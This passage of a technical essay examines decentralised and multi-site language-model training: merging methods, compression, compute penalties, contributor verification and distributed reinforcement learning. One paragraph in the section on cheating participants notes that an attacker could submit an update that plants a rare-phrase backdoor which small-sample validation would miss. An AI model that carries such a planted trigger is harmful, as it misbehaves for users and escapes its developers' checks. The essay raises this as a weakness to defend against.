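This hardly matters for a follower with only two sites. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model with 5-second steps, each site would send about 22 gigabits every 150 seconds. That averages roughly 150 Mbps, compared with 800 Mbps for merging 4-bit values every 100 steps. To keep waiting time below 5% of computing time, the sites would need a link of about 3 Gbps.

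### Splitting the model among its owners

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model, so a larger model needs participants with more memory. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, a recent Nvidia data centre chip. Pluralis instead uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only some of the layers.

Pluralis-8B has seven stages, and each stage has copies on several machines. Programs called trainers, which need no graphics chip, send each piece of text through one machine per stage and then send the gradients back along the same route. The trainers give faster machines more work and skip those that stop responding.

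The difficulty is the traffic between stages. For each token, one stage sends 5,120 numbers to the next. A piece of 4,096 tokens is therefore 671 megabits and takes more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbps connection. Pluralis cuts this traffic a hundredfold by changing the model itself. It restricts the layers' outputs to about 51 fixed directions, so a machine can send 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. The next machine rebuilds the original numbers from these and a fixed part it already stores.

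Transmission loses no information, but a model with this restriction could still perform worse than one without it. Snewin cites earlier work in which models of about this size performed much like standard ones.

Machines that hold the same stage must also keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The machines keep training while this happens. If a parameter was 1.00 when a machine sent it and the group's average is 0.96, the machine subtracts 0.04 from the parameter's current value. If training has meanwhile raised the parameter to 1.02, it becomes 0.98, which preserves the 0.02 added by training.

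In the middle stages, where outside contributors took part, machines typically waited 0.14 seconds for data and computed for 0.28 seconds. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mbps did not affect how much work a contributor did. Contributors with the highest latency did about 40% less work than those with the lowest, though they also tended to have weaker chips.

This kind of training should get easier as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so each unit of computing needs half the bandwidth. But larger stages also take longer to download when a machine joins.

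### Machines that come and go

Covenant AI kept spare peers so that any that left were easy to replace. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the system accepted 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20 per round. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run.

Even so, participation was lower than planned, and the engineers had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to extend the run. When progress began to level off late in training, they found that reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. Participants could join freely, but the run still needed people to monitor it and adjust its settings.

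A machine that joins Pluralis-8B downloads its stage from a saved copy, which is usually out of date by the time it arrives. If the machine contributed straight away, it would pull the others back towards old parameters, so it first spends 400 steps receiving averages without adding to them, which is long enough for every parameter to be averaged. For another 100 steps, it processes text to rebuild its optimiser's running records, still without affecting the averages. At about 50 seconds per step, a new machine takes about seven hours to start contributing fully.

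Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the 40 days and saw no jumps in the model's error as new machines finished this process. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

This tolerance has a limit. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, learning slowed clearly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging, and sped up again once the faulty machines had gone. Pluralis therefore has a machine shut itself down if it fails two out of three rounds.

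Pluralis also relied on a stable core of its own machines. It ran the first and last stages entirely by itself and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. Only the core machines calculated the averages, because if a machine doing this fails, part of the stage goes without averaging on every machine. The run shows that training can survive a lot of turnover around such a core, but not that it would survive without one.

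### Participants who may cheat

Organizers of an open run must expect some participants to want payment without doing the work. A participant could copy someone else's update, or send random numbers, which take almost no computation to produce. Prime Intellect and Nous avoided most of this problem in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B by admitting only participants they had approved.

Covenant AI let anyone join and used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to accept and reward. A validator program judges a peer's update by whether applying it lowers the model's error on a small amount of text. The validator tests only some peers in each round and keeps a long-term ranking, so one lucky result has little effect on a peer's rank.

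Gauntlet also assigns each peer its own share of the text. If a peer's update improves the model more on other text than on that share, the peer probably did not do the assigned training, so Gauntlet gives it a negative score. The system rescales accepted updates towards their median size so that no peer can dominate the merge by sending a very large one. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants provide computing for AI.

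This works well against laziness, because a peer can earn a good score only by sending an update that helps the model. It protects less well against sabotage. An attacker could send an update that lowers the error on ordinary text but also trains the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. A test on small samples of text would probably miss this.

Pluralis checks the participants instead of their updates. A central service confirms that each machine runs unmodified software, tests its hardware and connection, and gives it a signed credential that the other machines can verify. The credential expires quickly, so Pluralis can exclude a machine by not renewing its credential. Snewin called the software check in the earlier run a weak form of verification and wanted to add training methods that tolerate malicious participants.

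Contributors also need a reason to take part if a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) that contributors could share the income from the finished model, but only if nobody can take a copy and use it for free. Splitting the model into stages helps, though a patient attacker could keep rejoining under new names and collect the stages one by one.

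One proposed defense against someone copying the model stage by stage is to keep changing the stages' parameters in ways that cancel out. In a toy model, the first stage multiplies its input by 2 and the second by 3, so the result is six times the input. The stages can switch to 10 and 0.6, and later to 40 and 0.15, without changing the result. An attacker who copied the first stage when it was 10 and the second when it was 0.15 would have a model that multiplies by 1.5 instead of 6. Real stages use random matrices instead of single numbers.

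In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the model's output. Repairing a set of mismatched stages took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. If that also held for very large models, stealing one would cost nearly as much as training it.

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds all of the model's parameters. For Pluralis-8B, this was true of contributors, whose machines each held one stage. But Pluralis itself had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of each stage. It could therefore assemble the whole model, so contributors to a run like this have to trust its operator.

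### What became of Consilience 40B

Consilience 40B ran on Psyche, Nous Research's training network. It exchanged updates after every step, unlike the other runs that split the text among full copies of a model. Its optimiser prioritises large updates and lets small ones build up until they matter, much like error feedback. Nous's *Democratizing AI* explains that the network can send just the sign of each selected value, because the size adds almost no useful information. This cuts the messages to less than a third of their size.

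The resulting model was poor. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the run, and it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give about 25%. INTELLECT-1 did better on all seven of their benchmarks with about a fifth of the computation.

Nous then presented the run as a successful test of the network and announced that it would train several new models in parallel, moving "from provability to performance". PsycheFoundation, which publishes the network's models, last updated the Consilience 40B checkpoints in August 2025. It then published a series of 4-billion-parameter models named after different mixtures of training text. This suggests Nous was looking for better data, but it doesn't show whether the text, the optimiser or something else had held Consilience back.

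Nous has since used Psyche for a smaller task. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that Nous post-trained on the network from an existing open model with 36 billion parameters. Nous also released a version trained centrally. Post-training takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, so Hermes 4.3 is not a replacement for Consilience.

### How the models compare with centrally trained ones

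Lidin and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on the three larger-scale internet runs and on models trained in ordinary clusters. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | FLOP | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
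| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as K2, which took slightly more computation to train, and not far behind LLaMA-2-70B, which took almost twice as much. After further training for conversation, the Covenant model scored 63.9% on school mathematics, compared with 79.0% for K2, but did better than K2 on harder mathematics and on following instructions.

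The comparison favors Covenant-72B because LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024, and developers have since learned to select better training text. A centralized run in 2026 with the same amount of computation would probably produce a stronger model than K2. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes. Their results rule out severe damage from SparseLoCo, but the better text could be masking moderate damage.

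Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model that appeared around the same time and used a similar amount of computation. This is encouraging, but the Qwen model specialises in programming, and a single match is weak evidence about the average loss.

Pluralis made the most controlled comparison. It trained a second model on the same text in an ordinary cluster, with the same restriction on the layers and the same sparse averaging. The second model had a slightly lower error throughout its run, which stopped at 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Unreliable machines and failed exchanges account for the gap. The comparison doesn't measure how the restriction and the averaging affected the error, since both models had them.

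### Whose machines they are

Most of these training runs over the internet used data centre hardware rather than home computers. INTELLECT-1 needed servers with eight H100s and Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s per peer, which hardly anyone has at home. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* discusses using idle chips in data centres, and Nous Research says the machines that trained Hermes 4.3 were also spread across data centres.

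Pluralis came closest to the popular image of training on home computers. It admitted only consumer and workstation graphics cards, plus one data centre card, the L40S. Yet the typical contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory and could download at 703 Mbps. A home computer has much less memory, so many of these machines were probably rented servers with consumer cards. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common card.

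The network's total computing power was also modest. About 26 H100s running at the speed of Avraham and colleagues' centralized baseline could have processed text as fast as the whole Pluralis-8B network, which used its computing power 63% as efficiently as that baseline. Pluralis itself supplied much of the power. Its machines in the first and last stages had 30% of the total, and its share was over half if its machines in the middle stages used the same chips.

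More people wanted to contribute than Pluralis let in. It capped outside machines at about 60 at a time, and 330 took part over the run. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once, typically after waiting almost six hours. The Covenant-72B run was larger and used an average of at least 135 B200s, equivalent to roughly 300 H100s. The largest single site in May 2026 had about 2,500 times as much computing power as that run.

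## How much is lost as sites are added and models grow

A developer who spreads a run over several sites or many machines can lose part of the computing power in three ways. Chips may sit idle waiting for data from elsewhere, which is the main loss in synchronous training over fibre. Merging rarely keeps the chips busy, but the model may learn less from the same computation. Compressing the exchanged updates can make them less accurate. Expressing these losses as a penalty makes them comparable. At a penalty of 1.5, a run needs 1.5 times as much computation as a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

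### Waiting

Engineers can directly measure the time sites spend waiting for data from each other. Nvidia's training run between Chicago and Virginia lost less than 4% of its speed, and Epoch AI's 23-site design allows a 5% delay. With a 5% delay, eight sites do about as much work as 7.6 sites with no delay.

*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training across sites should be as close to synchronous as possible, but that full synchrony is infeasible over wide-area networks because the chips would idle too much. It proposes that small groups of sites exchange updates in rotation, on a schedule fitted to the network. Nvidia's test, however, suggests full synchrony is feasible if the link is good enough.

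Merging less often saves less bandwidth than the gap between merges suggests, especially if the chips must rarely wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needs 687 Gbps and merging every 100 steps needs 72 Gbps, a saving of less than tenfold. To keep them computing 50% of the time, the two methods need 324 and 4.3 Gbps, a 75-fold saving. This is probably because data parallelism can send gradients during most of a step in the simulation, whereas computation stops during each merge in the original DiLoCo.

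### What Google measured

The same Google team made the most detailed measurements of how much learning is lost when replicas merge infrequently. It trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas split each batch equally and merged every 30 steps. For each combination, the team searched over learning rates, outer learning rates and batch sizes, and kept the best result. It then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters on up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

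The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data parallelism. Loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token of unseen text. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%.

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Penalty for 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
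| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.8 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.3 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |

The penalties in the last column come from interpolating between model sizes. With eight replicas, the 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.351, which a data-parallel model with about 2.1 billion parameters would have matched. The team trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model took (2.4/2.1)² ≈ 1.3 times as much computation.

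Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo gained on data parallelism at every step up in size. The team fitted a curve to the losses for each number of replicas, where *N* is the number of parameters:

- data parallelism: loss ≈ 18.13 × *N*<sup>−0.0953</sup>
- four replicas: loss ≈ 19.76 × *N*<sup>−0.0992</sup>
- eight replicas: loss ≈ 21.05 × *N*<sup>−0.1018</sup>

DiLoCo's loss starts higher than that of data-parallel training but falls faster as models grow. Its loss curve crosses the data-parallel curve at about 4 billion parameters with four replicas, and at about 10 billion with eight. If that trend held, merging the replicas only rarely would not increase a frontier model's loss.

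The larger models don't support this for four replicas. At 10 billion parameters, the curves predict a loss about 0.35% lower than data parallelism's, but the measured loss was 0.29% higher. The gap was 0.26%, 0.27% and 0.29% for the three largest models, so it had stopped shrinking. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match its own losses.) Larger models need more extra computation to make up each percent of loss, so a constant gap means a growing compute penalty, here from about 6% to about 9%. The gap may have stopped shrinking because the two largest models were tuned less carefully, or because there is a real limit to the improvement.

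The curves are also too inaccurate to distinguish such small differences. The data-parallel curve gives a loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, but the measured loss was 2.09. That error of 0.07 is more than ten times the gap between the methods.

Infrequent merging had a clearer benefit for batch size. At 2.4 billion parameters, the best batch size for eight replicas was about 3.5 times that for data parallelism, according to the team's fitted laws. A developer with enough chips could therefore finish training sooner, even at a single site. The results also held when the team used 4 and 16 times as much text, though it tested this with at most four replicas.

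### From eight replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI reads these results as a penalty of 1.5 for going from one replica to eight. It gives no working, but a second law from Charles and colleagues, which covers all numbers of replicas *M* at once, leads to a similar figure:

loss ≈ 19.2 × *N*<sup>−0.0985</sup> × *M*<sup>0.0116</sup>

Using eight DiLoCo replicas instead of one multiplies the loss by 8<sup>0.0116</sup>, or 1.024. To make up for this, the model must have 1.28 times as many parameters, which takes 1.28² ≈ 1.6 times as much computation. Based on the measured losses, the factor is about 1.5 for the models with 550 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and 1.4 for the one with 2.4 billion. These penalties are higher than those in the table because they are relative to one DiLoCo replica, which did better than data parallelism.

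Epoch AI then extends the penalty to 10,000 machines, a step it calls naive. If every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5, then:

penalty = 1.5<sup>log₈ *M*</sup>

For *M* = 10,000, log₈ *M* is 4.43, and 1.5<sup>4.43</sup> is about 6.

| Equal sites or machines | Penalty | Worth, in perfectly joined sites or machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 2.25 | 28 |
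| 10,000 | 6 | 1,700 |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas, so a follower should divide its chips among as few as possible. By this formula, 10,000 chips at two sites are worth about 8,700, but 10,000 machines with one chip each are worth only 1,700. Two sites probably do better than the formula predicts, since the measured penalty for two replicas of the 2.4-billion-parameter model was about 1.06.

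### A test with 128 replicas

The formula extrapolates from a result for eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested part of that range in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* by training a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas. The loss rose by 0.5% from one replica to two, 1.9% from eight to 16 and 5.0% from 64 to 128, whereas under a power law it would rise by the same percentage with each doubling. With 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5% higher than with data parallelism.

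The penalty can be calculated directly from the results for their 512-million-parameter model. Trained on 64 replicas, it reached a loss of 2.863, almost the same as the 178-million-parameter model on one replica (2.869). The larger model took about eight times as much computation, so 64 replicas accomplished roughly what eight would have with no penalty. That makes the penalty about 8, while the formula gives only 2.25. For eight replicas of the same model, the measured penalty is 1.5, which matches Epoch AI's figure, so the formula fails only beyond the range it was derived from.

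Part of the damage may come from the small share of text each replica gets. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens for the smaller model, so each of 128 replicas got about 4,100 tokens per step. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified version of DiLoCo and finds that adding replicas always helps if each new one brings a full batch, but that dividing a fixed batch among more replicas adds noise. A large site, unlike a single small machine, has enough text in its share of the batch to estimate a precise gradient before merging with other sites.

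A bigger model wouldn't automatically solve this. If 10,000 machines divided DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300, hardly more than in the 128-replica test. Google's law for batch size implies that 10,000 replicas could use a total batch about 23 times as large as one replica could, but that also extrapolates from eight replicas. But the penalty for eight replicas fell as models grew, from about 2 at 178 million parameters to 1.5 at 512 million. The figure for 10,000 machines and a frontier model could therefore be well above or below six.

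Even on Google's own data, another formula predicted loss better than a power law. The team fitted four formulas to its smaller models and used them to predict the loss at 2.4 billion parameters. The most accurate one put the number of replicas in the exponent of the model size. That formula can't be extrapolated to 10,000 replicas either, because if adding replicas raises the loss, the formula predicts that with enough of them larger models will do worse than small ones.

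### How merging loses quality

Horoi and colleagues compare DiLoCo with model merging, in which developers combine models trained for different tasks into one. When the changes from different tasks conflict, averaging them makes the combined model worse at each task. DiLoCo's replicas all learn the same task, but they diverge between merges, and their changes conflict more as replicas are added or merges become less frequent.

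The team tried five merging methods in place of DiLoCo's simple averaging. The best one splits the averaged update for each matrix of parameters into directions, each with its own strength, and sets every strength to the average. If three directions have strengths of 9, 2 and 1, they all become 4. The team added momentum to this method and called the result IsoLoCo. Most of the improvement came from weakening the strongest directions, which suggests that a few directions have too much influence on ordinary merges.

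With IsoLoCo, the penalty at 512 million parameters falls from about 1.5 to 1.2 for eight replicas, and from about 8 to 3 for 64, each measured against the same method on one replica. A better merging rule can recover much of the lost learning. The largest model tested had a billion parameters, and the gain was already smaller at that size, with a loss 1.2% below DiLoCo's, compared with 2.4% below at 512 million.

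IsoLoCo also helps less when replicas merge rarely. With eight replicas, its loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's when they merged every 30 steps, but only 0.6% lower when they merged every 240 steps. A follower with a slow link would gain the least, because it has the most reason to merge rarely.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models tolerate longer gaps between merges. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps and found that the harm from longer gaps shrank as models grew. In contrast, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that lengthening the gap from 100 to 1,000 steps made little difference to a 160-million-parameter model but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. However, the small model was also trained on different text, so size may not explain the difference, and Charles and colleagues did not test gaps as long as 1,000 steps.

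### Why some tests find no loss

In several tests, infrequent merging matched or beat data parallelism. Much of the disagreement between results comes from the choice of baseline. In Google's tuned experiments, DiLoCo with a single replica beat data parallelism at every model size tested, and two replicas never beat one. A single replica saves no communication, and its advantage comes from the outer optimiser's momentum, which a developer with one site can also use. Likewise, at 512 million parameters, IsoLoCo beat data parallelism with up to 16 replicas but did best with one.

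Tuning can affect loss more than the choice between DiLoCo and data parallelism. Google had two ways of predicting good settings for DiLoCo at 10 billion parameters. With one replica, they led to losses of 2.103 and 2.086, a difference of 0.8%. DiLoCo with two replicas beat data parallelism by 0.19%, but Google had only one prediction for data parallelism, and slightly better settings for it could have reversed the result.

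Small losses are hard to see in benchmark scores. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* bases its claim of parity with eight replicas mainly on average benchmark scores, and attributes small differences to noise. In its tests, training a 2-billion-parameter model with data parallelism on 50 times as much text raised the average text score by 9.4 points. At that rate, a penalty of 1.3 would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, about as large as the differences the team found in both directions. The claim of parity is therefore compatible with a penalty of 1.3, but also with no penalty, since the team had improved the merging rule.

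Model size alone doesn't explain why the results differ. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, synchronous training remained the best method at both 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The most plausible reading of all these tests is that training with two or four well-tuned replicas wastes less than 10% of the computation, while training with eight wastes between nothing and 50%. With dozens of replicas, current methods can waste most of the computation, at least for small models.

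### What compression adds

Compression can reduce accuracy further, but it's hard to measure by how much. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) combines merging every 128 steps with sending only selected parts of the momentum. It reports 2.5% higher perplexity than DiLoCo while sending 16 times less data, and 6% higher perplexity than data parallelism while sending 3,000 times less. Because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, the 6% increase corresponds to a loss less than 2% higher.

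Nedelkoski and colleagues trained a language model with only three layers on two or four machines. Their paper gives perplexities of both 35.5 and 36.3 for what appears to be the same setting. The strongest compression also did better than the weakest, which they attribute to noise. Differences of that size are as large as the loss in quality they were trying to measure.

Google's tests of 4-bit rounding suggest that mild compression causes little loss, but nobody has measured the loss from the much stronger compression in Covenant-72B. If developers need both strong compression and many replicas, the penalties will probably multiply. For example, a compression penalty of 1.1 and a merging penalty of 1.5 would give a combined penalty of 1.65.

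### The untested range

The best evidence comes from models far below the frontier. Google's largest tuned comparison with eight replicas used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 700,000 times less than Grok 4. Its four-replica model with 10 billion parameters used about 40,000 times less than Grok 4. Covenant-72B was trained with compute within a factor of 1,000 of Grok 4's, but there is no controlled comparison for it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold per year, so the gap to the newest models is probably larger.

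Meta chooses to stay out of this range. To keep debugging simple, Li and colleagues consider only methods they call lossless, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged. They don't report measuring a loss from rare merging, so their choice is weak evidence that the loss is large. But it makes sense for a company that can afford fibre. In Epoch AI's design, the network adds less than 1% to construction costs, so accepting even a 5% learning penalty to save on the network would be a bad trade.

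One experiment in a single data centre could settle most of this. The model learns the same way wherever the replicas are, so a laboratory can run them all in one place and merge them rarely. It would train models with 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters using one, two, four, eight and 64 replicas, and using ordinary data parallelism, with the same text and equally careful tuning for each. Repeating some runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is noise. At 64 replicas, the laboratory would test both a fixed total batch and one that grows with the number of replicas, to find out which causes the damage.

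Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do that in about three and a half days, so a leading laboratory could easily afford the whole series. If the penalty for eight replicas fell from 1.3 towards 1.0, a follower could rent ordinary connections instead of buying fibre. If it levelled off at 1.1, eight sites would lose almost a tenth of their computing power, and a follower that could get fibre should buy it.

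## Whether reinforcement learning loosens the need for one site

These losses arise because several groups of chips train the model at the same time and have to combine their results. In reinforcement learning, most of the machines only run the model to generate text, which takes much less coordination. A developer can therefore make more use of scattered sites as it devotes more of its computing to generating text.

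### How a run works

A reinforcement-learning run on a language model has three parts. Generators run the model to produce many attempts at a problem. A scorer grades each attempt, for example by checking a mathematics answer or running tests on a program. The trainer then updates the model to make the better attempts more likely, and sends the new parameters to the generators.

A common method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, 4 of them correct, and each scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The simplest version subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score, so correct attempts get a weight of +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

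No attempt depends on any other, so generators at different sites never have to exchange data.

### How much data has to move

At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 800 gigabits, which a 10 Gbps connection can deliver in 80 seconds. INTELLECT-3, a model of about this size, took around 1,500 seconds per training step, so delivering the model once per step would require an average of 0.53 Gbps. Training the same model across two sites using data parallelism with 5-second steps would require 320 Gbps, 600 times as much.

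The generators send back even less. Each INTELLECT-3 step used 4,096 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens. If a token and its probability together take 8 bytes, all the generators combined send at most 17 gigabits per step.

A site with many generators needs to receive the parameters only once, because it can then copy them over its own network. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test of this between two data centres, in which the first group of generators waited 2.5 seconds for the parameters of a 9-billion-parameter model and the others waited 0.45 seconds.

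Developers can also send only the parameters that have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the values the generators use stay the same from one step to the next. This happens because generators usually store each parameter in a 16-bit format, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's size. For a parameter of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, but a typical step changes the parameter by only 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, so the generators' value changes after about 13 steps in the same direction.

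This saving depends on the small weight updates in reinforcement learning. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuroraRL* that pretraining uses learning rates about a hundred times higher.

In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, the full model is 1,024 gibibytes and the average update is 20.3 gibibytes, or 2% of the model's size. The table applies that share to the 100-billion-parameter model.

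| Connection | All parameters | Only the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 80 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 Gbps | 13 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 100 Mbps | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes |

Even the slowest of these connections could deliver the changes in about a tenth of a 1,500-second step. Fireworks AI also sends a complete copy now and then, which slightly reduces the saving. Over 50 steps, it sent 94% less data than full copies would have required. Finding the changes can also require extra storage. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) notes that several systems have to keep a full copy of the previous parameters for comparison.

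### Learning from an older model's attempts

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generators stop while the trainer updates the model, and the trainer stops while the generators make new attempts. Asynchronous training lets both run at the same time. While the trainer turns version 10 of the model into version 11, the generators keep making attempts with version 10 or an older one, and the trainer uses those attempts later.

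Those attempts are then stale, because an older model wrote them. The trainer can partly correct for this by comparing how likely each token was under the old model and the new one. If the probability rose from 10% to 12%, the ratio is 1.2, and the token counts 1.2 times as much. If it fell from 10% to 1%, the ratio is 0.1. INTELLECT-3's developers ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5, so they would have ignored that one.

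Researchers disagree about how much staleness a run can tolerate. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four steps old, and its rewards rose as fast as in a synchronous run. Ruan and colleagues say that delays of several steps harm the model, and they designed their system to keep the delay to one step. The learning rule also matters. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) saw rewards collapse under one rule with delays of up to eight steps, so they used another.

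Distance causes only a small part of the staleness, which developers accept even at one site. INTELLECT-3's generators switched to new parameters mid-attempt, and the team discarded an attempt only if more than eight versions of the model had contributed to it. Without these updates, each step took more than twice as long. Adding 80 seconds of delivery to a 1,500-second step makes attempts only slightly staler.

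### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, which had pretrained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, used this approach in 2025 to improve QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The trainer ran on a cluster the company trusted, and anyone could contribute generators. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at over 800. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or online handle, so some of them probably ran many machines.

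Sending the 62-gigabyte model to the generators took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, the generators then took about 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for the next step. The total of 43 minutes was about two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, so the trainer used attempts from a model two steps old and rarely had to wait.

The generators used 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, a ratio the team elsewhere rounds to 4 to 1. This is surprisingly high. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so at 4.5 to 1 the generators would have produced over 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. The team discarded problems on which all 16 attempts got the same score, and the figure may also include computing power that the generators had but didn't fully use.

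Checking strangers' work is easier here than in pretraining, because the work is text that a particular model should have written. Each generator stored a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then ran the same model over the finished text and compared the results with the fingerprints. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, because the machine processes all the tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. Other tests caught generators that stopped early to save work or let a smaller model choose the tokens. A fixed formula assigned the problems so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones. Prime Intellect removed machines that failed a check and penalised their owners.

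The system worked, but the model improved very little:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 (AIME) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 (AIME) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain amounts to less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The model also failed to learn to think for a requested number of tokens, which was one of the run's two goals. Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it means INTELLECT-2 provides little evidence about how much a model can learn this way, though it does show that scattered generators can keep a trainer supplied.

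### Why INTELLECT-3 stayed at one site

For its next model, Prime Intellect put everything in one cluster of 512 H200 chips. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and spent two months on training and preliminary experiments. The reinforcement learning used 60 servers, 16 for the trainer and 44 for generators.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on the 2024 mathematics test, compared with 84.6 for the original developer's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. Its scores were still rising when training stopped. This is a much better result than INTELLECT-2's, but the two runs differ in too many ways for this to show an advantage of using one site.

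Senghaas and colleagues say they used a fast network because the slowest gradient exchanges limit the speed of distributed training. This is a reason to keep the trainer's chips together, but the generators don't exchange gradients. Bandwidth wouldn't have ruled out remote generators, since even a full 16-bit copy of the model would cross a 10 Gbps line in under three minutes of a 25-minute step. The team's software can also use generators in several clusters. Convenience is a likelier reason for keeping the generators at the same site. The team had already used all 512 chips to train the model on worked examples, which is ordinary synchronous training, and could then assign most of them to generation.

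### Runs across regions in 2026

The largest published example comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. After each step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model, a few gigabytes, to cloud storage. Generators in the United States and Europe downloaded them, so they needed no direct link to the training cluster. Some services failed during the run without stopping it.

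Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Its score on Cursor's own programming benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, close to the 63.9 scored by GPT-5.4, then one of the strongest models. The improvement on public benchmarks was smaller, and part of it came from further pretraining. Cursor doesn't compare the run with one at a single site, but the run shows that a company can improve a very large model with generators on two continents. Fireworks AI, which supplied the generators and sells this service, argues that companies no longer need one giant cluster for reinforcement learning.

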